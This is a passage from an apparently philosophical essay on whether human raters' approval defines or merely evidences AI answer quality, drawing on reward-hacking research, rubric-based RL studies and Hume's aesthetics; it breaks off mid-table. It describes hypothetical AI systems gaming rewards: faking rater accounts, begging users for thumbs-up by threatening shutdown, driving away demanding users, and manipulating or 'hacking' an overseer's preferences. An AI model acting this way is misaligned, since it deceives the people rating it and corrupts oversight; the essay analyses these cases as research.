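Unlike legislators, the people who rate chatbot answers were not elected. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues admit that their raters were "clearly not representative" of the people the system would affect. To save money, they had only one person label most comparisons.

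Coyne agrees that a lone annotator has no authority, but he thinks a group of raters could acquire it if the designers selected them at random, or to represent the population, and agreed to be bound by their decisions. He sees such a group as a "mini-legislature", and some philosophers argue for choosing political representatives by lot. He considers the objection that raters answer to the company that hires them, and replies that a company could keep its raters at arm's length, as governments do with the independent agencies they create.

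This shows that raters could have authority, but it doesn't show that many of them do. An agency is independent largely because ministers can't dismiss its members for an unwelcome decision. To give raters similar independence, a company would have to commit in advance to training on verdicts it disliked, and Coyne concedes that designers seldom explicitly agree to this. His best examples of authority in the literature also leave many decisions to the designers. In "jury learning", a method from 2022, whoever deploys the system chooses which groups sit on the jury and in what proportions.

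The company's consent can give raters only the authority the company already has. It can let them choose its chatbot's tone, but it can't let them decide for outsiders if it has no right to do so itself. Representation is supposed to supply the missing authority, but it is unclear which population the raters should represent. Ouyang and colleagues list the developer, its customers, their end users and the wider public, and say that no system could satisfy everyone. They also suggest that raters from a minority should perhaps count for more when a text mainly affects that minority, in which case giving each rater an equal vote wouldn't be fair.

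Coyne describes a variant of training with AI feedback, called Collective Constitutional AI, that seems more promising. A representative group chooses general principles, and an AI applies them to particular outputs. The group's members know what they are deciding, while someone comparing two replies about flights to Atlanta probably doesn't. The variant also partly answers the worry about votes that nobody cast, because the group does vote on the principles and intends them to cover outputs no one has seen. The AI can still misapply a principle, as a court can misapply a law.

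### Gaming as corruption of the procedure

If raters have authority, the reward is meant to carry out their decisions. A system games the reward by corrupting the rating procedure, so that the reward rises without a valid decision from the raters. If a kidnapper forces raters to approve answers, their votes are void whether or not the answers deserved approval. Similarly, a system that created fake rater accounts or altered the records would be gaming the reward even if its answers were excellent. On the authority view, the fake votes are objectionable because the people entitled to decide didn't cast them, whereas someone who sees ratings as evidence would object that the votes carry no information about quality.

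A model can also exploit quirks of the reward model without influencing the raters. It then earns reward for predicted approval that no rater would have given.

Persuasion is harder to classify. Election candidates may flatter voters but not bribe them, and people have long disputed how far candidates may mislead them. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study who accepted convincing wrong answers were free to reject them. If those raters had authority, their approval would be valid unless the procedure had a rule against misleading them. Developers who want to rely on raters' authority therefore have to say which methods of winning approval are allowed, and they can't determine that just by counting approvals.

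Developers can also corrupt the procedure by removing raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters can change the majority verdict. This is ordinary quality control if ratings are evidence of quality, but if raters have the authority to decide, it is more like taking away people's votes because they changed their minds.

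## Whether a reward defined by approval can be gamed

Someone who thinks that approval defines quality may claim a practical advantage over the other views, which is that a reward based on approval can't be gamed. The argument is short:

1. A system games its reward only if the reward rises and quality doesn't.
2. Quality is approval.
3. So if the reward is also approval, it can't rise unless quality does, and no system can game it.

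A formal definition seems to support this. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions by how they rank policies, where a policy is a complete way for a system to behave. J₁(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect under the first function, and J₂(π) is the total under the second. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

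$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from π to π′ then raises the first reward and lowers the second. If developers train on the first but care about the second, the system could get worse while its score improves.

If both functions are approval, the pair would be hackable only if π had both a lower and a higher total than π′, which is impossible. Identical rewards are therefore unhackable in every environment. Skalse and colleagues set such cases aside as "relatively uninteresting".

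The same result would hold for measures other than approval. A developer who defined a good answer as a long one and then rewarded length would also have an unhackable pair, and her system would produce very long answers. The argument shows only what would follow if its second premise were true and the reward really were approval, and it gives no reason to believe that premise.

A close match between reward and approval isn't enough to prevent gaming. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can only choose which rooms to clean, the omission is harmless, because no set of rooms earns more reward than another while being worth less. But if it can also toss a coin and clean the attic only on heads, that earns an expected reward of 0.5 and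 is worth 0.5 to the owner on average. Always cleaning the kitchen earns nothing and is worth 1. The coin toss earns more reward but is worth less, so the reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that when systems can act at random, a reward is unhackable with respect to the owner's values only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

This standard is very strict, since a pair of rewards can count as hackable even if no training run would find the two policies that make it so. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser standard, under which reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the stand-in reward does worse on the true reward than the system it started from. Identical rewards are not hackable by this standard either, at least if training succeeds in raising the reward. It is harder to establish whether any developer has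 a reward identical to approval.

### Training on predicted approval

Developers train language models on R, the reward model's score, which only predicts A, the raters' approval. The best-known measurements of the gap between the two come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to these labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score for its answers. At first both scores rose, but eventually the gold score fell while the smaller model's score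 kept rising.

Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for the gold score G when the system picks the best of n answers:

$$G(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here d measures how far the system's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly that rate falls. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Beyond that point the system would be reward hacking even by the looser standard. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

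Random error alone would not usually cause a fall in quality. It makes the top-rated answer worse than its rating suggests, but a higher rating still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that either the errors had an unusual distribution or something other than noise was involved.

This experiment is especially awkward for someone who equates quality with approval. The system ended up doing worse by the gold model's scores, which were correct by stipulation, so she can't reply that the raters were mistaken or that approval didn't capture something.

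More data reduces the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the system may drift from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. The reason for the logarithm is fairly intuitive. Comparisons provide no information about answers that nobody compared, so in the simplest version of their theory the system can do no better than pick the best answer among those that somebody did. The best of a growing number of random draws from a bell curve improves only very gradually. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, and so raises the achievable improvement by only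 about 41%. Developers who let the system drift much further than log M gain nothing from the extra drift and risk making it worse.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem in training with rubrics. An AI verifier marked each answer against weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of the criteria that the answer met. The researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions and another on about 19,800 science questions. They repeated both runs with two verifiers, the weak GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

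To check whether the gains were real, they had three much stronger models grade the same answers against the same criteria. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the verifier that all three models rejected.

| Verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

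By the end of training with the weak verifier, the model was mostly learning how to get credit it hadn't earned. This affected its answers. Its score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. About a third of the verifier's errors, the largest group, involved criteria with several parts. If a criterion required both a drug's dose and its main side effect, for example, the verifier might give credit for the dose alone. The strong verifier made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

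Replacing the weak verifier therefore helped a lot, but it didn't solve a separate problem with the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three judges to compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about 1.1 points more complete but 2.9 points less concise, 1.1 points less relevant and 0.9 points less accurate.

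The likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while less than 9% went to checking that its claims were true or that it avoided particular faults. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what it should mention. But the evidence is only correlational, and the researchers trained each version just once.

The judges were also AI models, although they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. Changing the question reversed the result, even though the same judges looked at the same answers. If human raters did the same, someone who defines quality by approval would have to decide which verdict she meant. She could say that only the overall verdict counts, in which case the rubric score is one more imperfect prediction of approval, and the model has gamed it.

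Later work has concentrated on detecting and reducing the problem. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in an AI judge to identify when a model begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out criteria at random during training. It treats a stronger judge's verdict as the best available estimate of quality, but not as the truth. Studies like these don't depend on any particular view of quality, because they only need one judge to be better than another. Someone who thinks approval defines quality can accept their results and say that the better judge is closer to what raters would approve of in favourable conditions.

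### Clicks that don't express approval

Suppose a reward model predicted raters' clicks perfectly. The reward would still not be approval if some of the clicks expressed none.

Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and a chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. It is hard to believe that her opinion changed so much. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference. In another case, an annotator rated a chatbot reply that merely repeated the user's words at 1 on one occasion and 47 on another, probably because he didn't read it carefully at least one of those times.

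Inattention might explain many of these ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies also appear among annotators who pass attention checks. Which explanation is right matters little here, because an inattentive annotator's click is no better an expression of approval than a click from someone with no opinion.

Working conditions can make such clicks more common. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), which reposts a newspaper investigation, describes a rater of Google's AI products who was under pressure to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. A hurried rater may still approve of the answer she picks, or she may pick one just to get to the next task.

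Sometimes no person has judged the answer. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it*, citing 404 Media, reports that OpenAI removed contractors from projects after discovering that they had used AI for reviews that people were supposed to do. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors check the contractors' work for such shortcuts.

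Clicks like these may be noise, in which case a system can exploit only the reward model's mistakes. Wu tested the extreme case by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of all pairs, so the labels carried no information. A reward model trained on these labels then picked the answer it scored highest from up to 64. The more answers it had to choose from, the higher the top score, which would have looked like steady progress to a developer who watched only that score. But a reward model trained on the original labels rated the chosen answers no higher than random ones. The model trained on random labels had also learned to favour longer answers.

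A system can also get users to click thumbs-up for reasons other than approval. For example, a chatbot could end each reply by saying that it will be shut down unless it gets more thumbs-up. Many users would click out of pity, without liking the reply any better. The recorded ratings would rise without any rise in approval, so even someone who thinks that approval defines quality should say that the chatbot is gaming its reward.

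If quality is defined as whatever gets clicks, a reward based on clicks cannot diverge from quality, but a chatbot that wins clicks by pleading for them would then count as having improved its answers. Defining quality as approval given in favourable conditions avoids this, but no system trains directly on such approval.

### Outputs that change the rater

Even when every click expresses real approval and the reward model predicts that approval perfectly, a problem remains if the output changes the person who approves of it.

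Wright's chameleon example involves a similar difficulty. A red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. According to the basic equation, it is red if and only if an observer would judge it red in good light. But when somebody turns on the light, the chameleon turns green to match the carpet, and the observer judges it green. The equation therefore implies that the chameleon wasn't red in the dark, although it was. Johnston called this the problem of "altering", because creating the right conditions for a judgement alters the fact being judged.

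According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright's solution was to move the conditions to the front of the equation, so that it implies nothing about the chameleon's colour in the dark.

When a rater reads an answer, the answer stays the same, but her beliefs, mood or tastes may change. Wright's solution is less useful here because she can't judge the answer before it has had any effect on her, whereas somebody can turn on the light before the observer looks at the chameleon. Favourable conditions that require a rater unchanged by the answer exclude everyone who learned something from it, while conditions that allow any change include people whom it manipulated.

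Asking for a rating can also change the rater's preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. They argue that people partly form their preferences while being asked about them.

In Christiano's example of his approval-directed agent, the agent's overseer, Hugh, rates two possible actions, X and Y. Action X would make Hugh more generous and raise all his ratings by 0.2, but he always rates Y 0.1 above X. If an unchanged Hugh would rate Y 0.6 and X 0.5, then after X he would rate Y 0.8 and X 0.7.

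| | Rating of X | Rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh unchanged | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Hugh changed by X | 0.7 | 0.8 |

An agent that maximizes the rating it actually receives chooses X, because the changed Hugh would rate X at 0.7, while the unchanged Hugh would rate Y at only 0.6. It does so although Hugh prefers Y both before and after the change. An agent that compares ratings by the same Hugh chooses Y. Its choice doesn't depend on whether Hugh has changed. If p is the probability that he has, the expected ratings are 0.5 + 0.2p for X and 0.6 + 0.2p for Y, so Y is always 0.1 higher.

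Both agents maximise Hugh's approval, so defining quality as approval doesn't determine which is doing its job. If a good action is one that gets a high rating when performed, X is better. Most people would say the first agent has gamed its reward. Someone who thinks approval defines quality can agree only if she specifies that the same Hugh must judge both actions.

Raters usually compare two answers side by side, which gives some protection against this. They judge both answers in the same mood, so a compliment that makes them generally more generous gives neither answer an advantage. But a user who gives a thumbs-up in an ordinary conversation has usually seen only one answer, and if the compliment puts her in a better mood, she rates that answer more generously.

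Comparing ratings by the same person doesn't help if the change reverses the person's preferences. In another of Christiano's cases, the agent can either do nothing or hack Hugh's mind. Suppose the unchanged Hugh would rate doing nothing at 0.9 and hacking at 0.1, and the hacked Hugh would give the opposite ratings. An agent that thinks Hugh is probably unchanged does nothing, but one that thinks he has probably been hacked prefers to hack him. The agent's choice affects whether he gets hacked, so its expectation could be self-fulfilling. Christiano thought several precautions would make this unlikely, including keeping each action too small to contain a whole plan for taking control and defining approval by how Hugh would rate an action if it didn't happen.

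### Fixing the rater at a time

Christiano's second precaution makes the unchanged Hugh the judge. More generally, a developer could define quality by what raters would have approved of at a particular time, such as before they encountered the system. The system would then gain nothing by making them easier to please. This resembles how the philosophers tie the definition to actual people, but it deals with changes in one person over time.

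In the main example of *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently doesn't want this, and rates the first such recommendation −100. Once he is a believer, he rates each further one +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will show him conspiracy theories if it plans over at least three rounds, because the total after three is +100. A system that maximizes the original Bob's approval will never show him one.

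But the result depends on when the developer fixes the standard. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the system will keep him one, and if he begins to doubt the theories, it will try to steer him back to them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on Charlie's preferences at a time when he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot encourages them, even though Charlie would have come to question them without the chatbot. Updating the standard periodically may not help, because a user whose old opinions the system has preserved will express them again.

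Judging outcomes by the rater's original preferences doesn't even guarantee that the system will leave him as he is. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate being one. A system that serves his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding what such a system should maximise. Six of them differ mainly in whose approval counts.

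| Whose approval counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making him easier to please |
| The person at the end | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The system may lock in his present outlook |
| The person as he would have become without the AI | The system can't help him to develop any further than that |
| One version of him, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to justify the choice |
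| Every version he could become | Often the system may do nothing at all |

The other two restrict the system more directly. One has it consider only the next step, but this can favour clickbait, which pleases a user at first and disappoints him later. The other forbids it to change how the person's preferences would have developed without it, which can leave it able to do very little. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight either encourage unwanted influence or are too cautious. They think an acceptable compromise may still be possible, because people manage to help one another without a theory of whose preferences should count.

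They also point out that the numbers in Bob's case don't show whether the influence is bad. Suppose the AI recommended opera instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob hated the first performance but loved all the later ones. The ratings could be the same, but many people would think the AI had done him a favour. Asking Bob doesn't settle either case, because he prefers his old standard before the change and his new one afterwards. A developer who wants to treat opera and conspiracy theories differently needs a reason other than what Bob approves of, perhaps that the conspiracy theories are false.

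Developers can't ask Bob as he was last year to rate an answer written today, so they have to rely on a reward model trained on his old ratings. The reward model's predictions become less reliable as the system's answers move further from the ones he rated, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. New ratings would correct the predictions, but they would come from people whom the system may already have changed.

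### What the definition rules out

Suppose a developer specifies exactly whose approval counts, and how and when they must express it, and defines quality by the result. The original argument does show that no output can then win that approval without being good. If raters in those conditions accept a convincing wrong answer, the answer is good by definition, and the system that produced it hasn't gamed anything. This rules out one kind of gaming, in which a system wins the specified approval without the quality that approval was supposed to indicate, but only by changing what counts as quality. The system behaves exactly as before, and anyone who acts on the wrong answer is still harmed.

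A system can still game a reward defined by approval by influencing who responds, how they respond, or when, all of which the developer had to specify. Suppose half of a chatbot's users approve of 90% of its answers and the other half, who are more demanding, approve of 40%, for an average of 65%. If the chatbot irritates the demanding users until they leave, the average rises to 90%, though nobody likes any answer more than before. A system can influence how people respond, as when a model satisfies the rubric but gets worse in the judges' overall opinion, or when a chatbot begs for clicks. It can also influence when they respond, for instance by asking for a rating right after giving reassuring advice, before the user can follow it.

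A defender can reply, correctly, that in all these cases the reward has risen without any rise in the approval that defines quality. Her definition therefore lets her recognise them as gaming, but it also makes the reward and that approval different things, so she can no longer claim that the reward can't be gamed. That claim holds only for a reward that is exactly the approval she specified, and developers have to train on predictions from the ratings they could collect.

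## Which view fits matters of taste

Approval might still define quality for some tasks, even if systems can game every reward that developers use in practice. Poems are the most likely case, because nobody can run a poem to see whether it works, as they could with a program. Of Lambert's two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish, one rhymed regularly and the other used looser lines about a three-second memory. If readers' approval doesn't make one of these poems better than the other, it is hard to think of a task where approval would define quality.

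The simplest version of the idea has a problem, though. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the philosopher David Hume describes two common thoughts about taste that seem to conflict. One is that every feeling is right, because a feeling doesn't represent anything outside itself that it could get wrong. The other is that some preferences are absurd. Hume thought anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton was as badly mistaken as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. He observes that people rely on the first thought when two works are nearly equal and forget it when the works are far apart.

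King, in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, explains that response-dependent theories of beauty became popular because they seem to resolve this conflict. In these theories, a poem's beauty depends on human responses, so it isn't a mysterious extra property of the poem, but only some responses count, so there is still a standard.

### The key in the wine

Hume illustrates his standard with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds a key on a leather thong at the bottom.

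The story seems to give only partial support to the view that approval is evidence of quality. The key was in the wine before anyone tasted it, but finding it confirmed only that the wine tasted of leather and iron, not that those tastes are faults. Hume thinks that beauty isn't in objects themselves, although objects have features naturally suited to please or displease us. A reader can be right or wrong about whether the goldfish poet twisted a sentence to reach a rhyme, but how much that matters depends on how readers respond to it.

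Hume compares general rules of criticism to the key in the wine barrel that proved the tasters right. He imagines a bad critic who insists on his own feeling about a poem. We can show him a principle, for example that padding weakens a line, and remind him of other poems where he felt this himself. If we point out the padding in the poem he is defending, he has to admit that he missed something. This argument relies on the critic's own responses throughout, so someone who thinks approval defines quality can accept it.

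Hume lists five marks of a true judge: good sense, delicacy (the ability to notice small features), practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He says the joint verdict of such judges "is the true standard of taste and beauty". The judges must also be calm and attentive, and read the work more than once. These conditions are much more demanding than the ones annotators work under.

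Hume argues that whether someone has the five marks of a good critic is a question of fact, and developers could check some of them. To test delicacy, they could put a line that breaks the meter into an otherwise regular poem and see which raters notice. To gauge practice, they could ask raters how much poetry they read. Good sense is harder to test, because developers would already need to know which verdicts are sensible.

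The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains that Hume's five marks of a good critic avoid the circularity of identifying good works by their judges and good judges by the works they endorse. But someone still has to decide whether a critic is delicate enough or has made the right comparisons, and those are also questions of value.

King argues that conditions such as sensitivity and good judgement can't be stated in purely descriptive terms, which moves a theory like Hume's towards the merit view. She also argues against leaving them out. Suppose a work flatters its audience, who therefore tend to appreciate it. If the work isn't good, then tending to win appreciation doesn't make a work good. If it is good, that is surely not because it flatters people.

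### Does the verdict make a poem good?

Hume's interpreters disagree about whether the judges' verdict defines beauty or is evidence of it. On one reading, which Jerrold Levinson and others defend, to call a poem beautiful is to say that it would please suitable people in suitable conditions. A poem could then be beautiful before any judge had read it, and the judges would only discover that it was. But its beauty would be a power to please, so human responses would still define beauty. This is close to the stronger version of the defining view.

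The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons to doubt that Hume held this theory. The claim that a vase is brittle is true or false even if nobody ever drops it, but Hume denies that judgements of taste are true or false. He also denies that we can work out that something is beautiful before we feel anything about it.

James Shelley disputes another part of Levinson's reading, the claim that a work's aesthetic value is nothing more than its power to give pleasure. If Shelley is right, the judges' pleasure could be a response to value the work already has, and their verdict would reveal that value rather than create it. Hume complicates the question by naming two standards, the rules of art and the judges' joint verdict. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* tries to solve this puzzle. If the rules are the real standard, the judges are merely better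 than the rest of us at applying them.

The interpreters also disagree about whether true judges would all reach the same verdict. Malcolm Budd sees no reason to expect people with the five marks to feel the same about a work. Shelley replies that "true judges will never disagree". Aesthetics Today's *Hume's Standard of Taste* (2016), a blog post about the exchange, describes Shelley as basically right but this claim as rather extreme. Shelley treats the judges as ideal critics, whereas others think Hume meant real critics, who are rare and have their own leanings.

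If a good poem is one that ideal critics would approve of, then approval from real readers is only fallible evidence that a poem is good. This is true even of a well-chosen panel, and developers have to rely on real readers because they cannot hire ideal critics.

Some of a poem's merits may not depend on responses to it in the right way. The looser goldfish poem might lead a reader to see her own forgetfulness differently. King points out that amusement at a joke is directed at the joke, but this insight is about the world rather than the poem. The insight also looks like a benefit of reading the poem, which would make it the wrong kind of reason to think the poem is good. Yet insight is one of the things people value most in art. King concludes that response-dependence probably explains some aesthetic qualities but not all.

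### When neither reader is wrong

Hume thinks some differences in taste are nobody's mistake. They come from temperament or from the customs of a reader's time and country. One reader loves concise writing and another loves ornament. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Such preferences are "innocent and unavoidable", and there is no standard to decide between them. It would be a mistake, though, to approve of only one kind of writing and condemn all the rest.

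Suppose Ann says the rhymed goldfish poem is better and Ben says the looser one is. They seem to contradict each other, yet neither seems to have made a mistake. Philosophers call this *faultless disagreement*. It is puzzling because if two people contradict each other, at least one of them should be wrong.

Defining a good poem as one that is disposed to please "us" is awkward if we are not all disposed to respond alike. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, considers what would follow. One possibility is that nothing is good, because nothing pleases everybody. Another is that a poem can only be good for Ann or good for Ben. In that case, when Ann calls a poem good and Ben says it isn't, both can be right, but they are talking about different things and don't disagree.

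Egan's solution is a relativist theory in which judgements of value are *de se*, or "about oneself". Two people at opposite ends of a corridor can both think "the exit is on my left". In one sense they think the same thing, although it may be true of one and false of the other. Similarly, when Ann accepts that the rhymed poem is better and Ben rejects it, they can have different attitudes to a single thought that is true of her and false of him, so neither has to be mistaken.

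This is less clearly a disagreement. If one person in the corridor says "the exit is on my left" and the other says "it isn't on mine", nobody thinks they are arguing. A relativist has to explain why Ann and Ben feel that they are arguing. Perhaps each expects the other to have similar tastes.

A theory like Egan's implies that a reward model's score for a poem should depend on the reader. Suppose half of all readers are like Ann and would choose the rhymed poem 88% of the time, while the other half are like Ben and would choose the looser one just as often. Each poem would win half the votes overall, so a reward model with one score per poem would rate them equal, even though hardly any reader thinks they are.

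### The right answers in WritingPreferenceBench

Researchers need an answer key to test reward models on creative writing. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) present WritingPreferenceBench, with 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts, in genres from poetry to advertising. The researchers removed texts with serious errors and say the remaining pairs are matched for correctness and length and differ only in subjective quality.

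Four standard reward models, which give each text a single score, picked the better text only 52.7% of the time on average, when guessing would achieve 50%. Fourteen general-purpose language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. The three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing averaged about 65% across the two languages, though one reached 81.8% in English.

Some of the details are reasons for caution. In English, the preferred texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840, so the average lengths don't match. Two of the four standard reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Individual models' scores on poetry vary widely, but judging by the percentages, there seem to have been only about 25 pairs of poems in English and 11 in Chinese.

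The "right" answers came from three trained annotators, who scored each text from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative enough to publish, and a 2 meant competent but predictable. The researchers kept a pair if at least two annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. Requiring two of the three to agree isn't demanding, because two must agree whenever all three take a side. The required gap in scores is a stronger test.

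The benchmark's right answer is therefore the text that people trained on a particular rubric found more creative. The annotators had trained for eight hours, which included discussing their disagreements over 50 examples. This was a sensible way to get consistent scores, but it also taught them a shared standard. A reader who wants a familiar, comforting poem about her grandmother's refrigerator (one of the benchmark's prompts) could reasonably reject that standard. The selection also removed pairs that the annotators judged roughly equal in quality, which are the pairs most likely to produce faultless disagreement.

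Scores on the benchmark, like the imagined audit of ten thousand answers, can't show whether approval defines quality or is evidence of it. The reward models may have failed to predict the approval that counts, or they may have failed to detect a quality that the annotators noticed.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its correct answers from readers' votes on a Reddit forum where people post short stories. The best reward models trained on 43,827 pairs of stories correctly picked the story with more votes in 78% of new pairs. Asking a reward model to reason first lowered its accuracy to 72%, although the best result on WritingPreferenceBench came from a model that reasons first.

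The researchers then had a reward model rank 64 AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts, and showed the highest- and lowest-ranked stories to 46 people recruited online. They chose the highest-ranked story only 56.4% of the time. The reward model had learned to predict one community's approval, and little of that ability carried over. But both the readers and the kind of story had changed, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

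### Expert and ordinary readers

If a panel's approval defines good writing, the choice of panel can reverse the result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programmes, and three language models to imitate the styles of 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers and 516 college-educated readers then judged pairs of passages without knowing which were by AI. No writer judged their own passages.

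When the models received only instructions and sample passages, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers preferred the AI's. The researchers then trained one model, GPT-4o, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. After this training, both groups preferred the AI's writing. The estimated chance of choosing it was 58% for an expert and 70% for a general reader.

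*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compares majority verdicts from the same 28 experts and 131 lay judges. The two papers report matching figures for how much the experts agreed, so they are not independent evidence about experts.

| How the AI learned the style | Pairs in which most experts preferred the AI's writing | Pairs in which most lay judges did |
|---|---|---|
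| From instructions and samples | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| From training on an author's books | 62.2% | 68.9% |

The two groups gave different reasons for their judgments. Lay judges often praised writing that flowed or was easy to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them. Experts discussed the narrator's voice, particular images and how a passage achieved its effect, and different experts often objected to the same flaw.

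Experts also agreed with one another much more than general readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues report agreement on writing quality on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts scored 0.41 in the first comparison and 0.67 in the second, while general readers scored 0.08 and 0.12. General readers leaned towards the AI on average but did not share much of a standard. They may have had varied tastes, or many may have had no firm preference.

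Hume would expect practised readers to agree more because they notice more, but they might also agree because they had similar teachers. One of the writers told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that students arrive at these programmes having read "all the same books", and another compared the programmes' homogenising effect to AI's. We should therefore expect high agreement whether the experts are detecting quality or have learned to like the same things.

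Someone who defines quality by approval can accept all of these results and say that the AI's first attempts were worse by the experts' standard and better by the general readers'. But she can't say whether they were better or worse without adding whose approval counts. Hume would choose the experts, but a publisher who wants to sell books might choose the general readers.

### Training models to write

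Developers can improve a model's creative writing without settling whose taste is right. *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a method presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, has an AI judge compare pieces of writing in pairs and gradually adds new criteria, which makes the judge harder to game. The method needs no human ratings for training, on the principle that recognising good writing is easier than producing it. Readers preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

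That is a large gain in preference, equivalent to a lead of about 0.9 points under the Bradley-Terry formula, but it is measured only against the model's earlier writing. King notes that a theory based on preference can explain why one thing is more beautiful than another but cannot, without more work, explain why anything is beautiful. Stories also have no equivalent of the tests Wen and colleagues ran on programs, which could show whether approval rose without quality.

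Many writing tasks include requirements that can be tested. *RLMR*, by Liao, Zhang and colleagues, gives the example of a request for an advertising slogan that starts with X and has no more than 15 words. A reward model trained on human preferences gave 8.9 to a 13-word slogan and 9.0 to a 16-word one, because it scored only the writing and not whether the slogan met the word limit.

One method uses one model to score the writing and another to check the requirements. If an answer breaks a requirement, the method lowers its score to below the average for its group. Suppose three answers score 8, 8 and 3, and the second breaks a requirement. The method takes 4 points off the second answer, leaving it at 4, below the new average of 5. Training then discourages that answer, however well written it is.

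Training a 32-billion-parameter model on writing scores alone raised its score on one writing benchmark from 6.14 to 7.05, but lowered the share of instructions it followed on another benchmark from 83.4% to 80.4%. The combined method raised both figures, to 7.93 and 86.7%. In a separate comparison, human experts preferred the combined method's writing 72.75% of the time.

A rater who overlooks a broken requirement is wrong, so her approval could define only the quality that remains to be judged once a poem has met the requirements. This supports splitting the request for a poem into two tasks, much as Coyne recommends, with one for meeting the requirements and one for matters of taste.

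### "I was wrong" or "I've changed"

Suppose a reader rated the rhymed goldfish poem 9 out of 10 in January, then 4 in June after reading many poems like it. How she explains the drop bears on whether her first rating defined the poem's quality or was evidence of it.

| Her explanation | What it supports |
|---|---|
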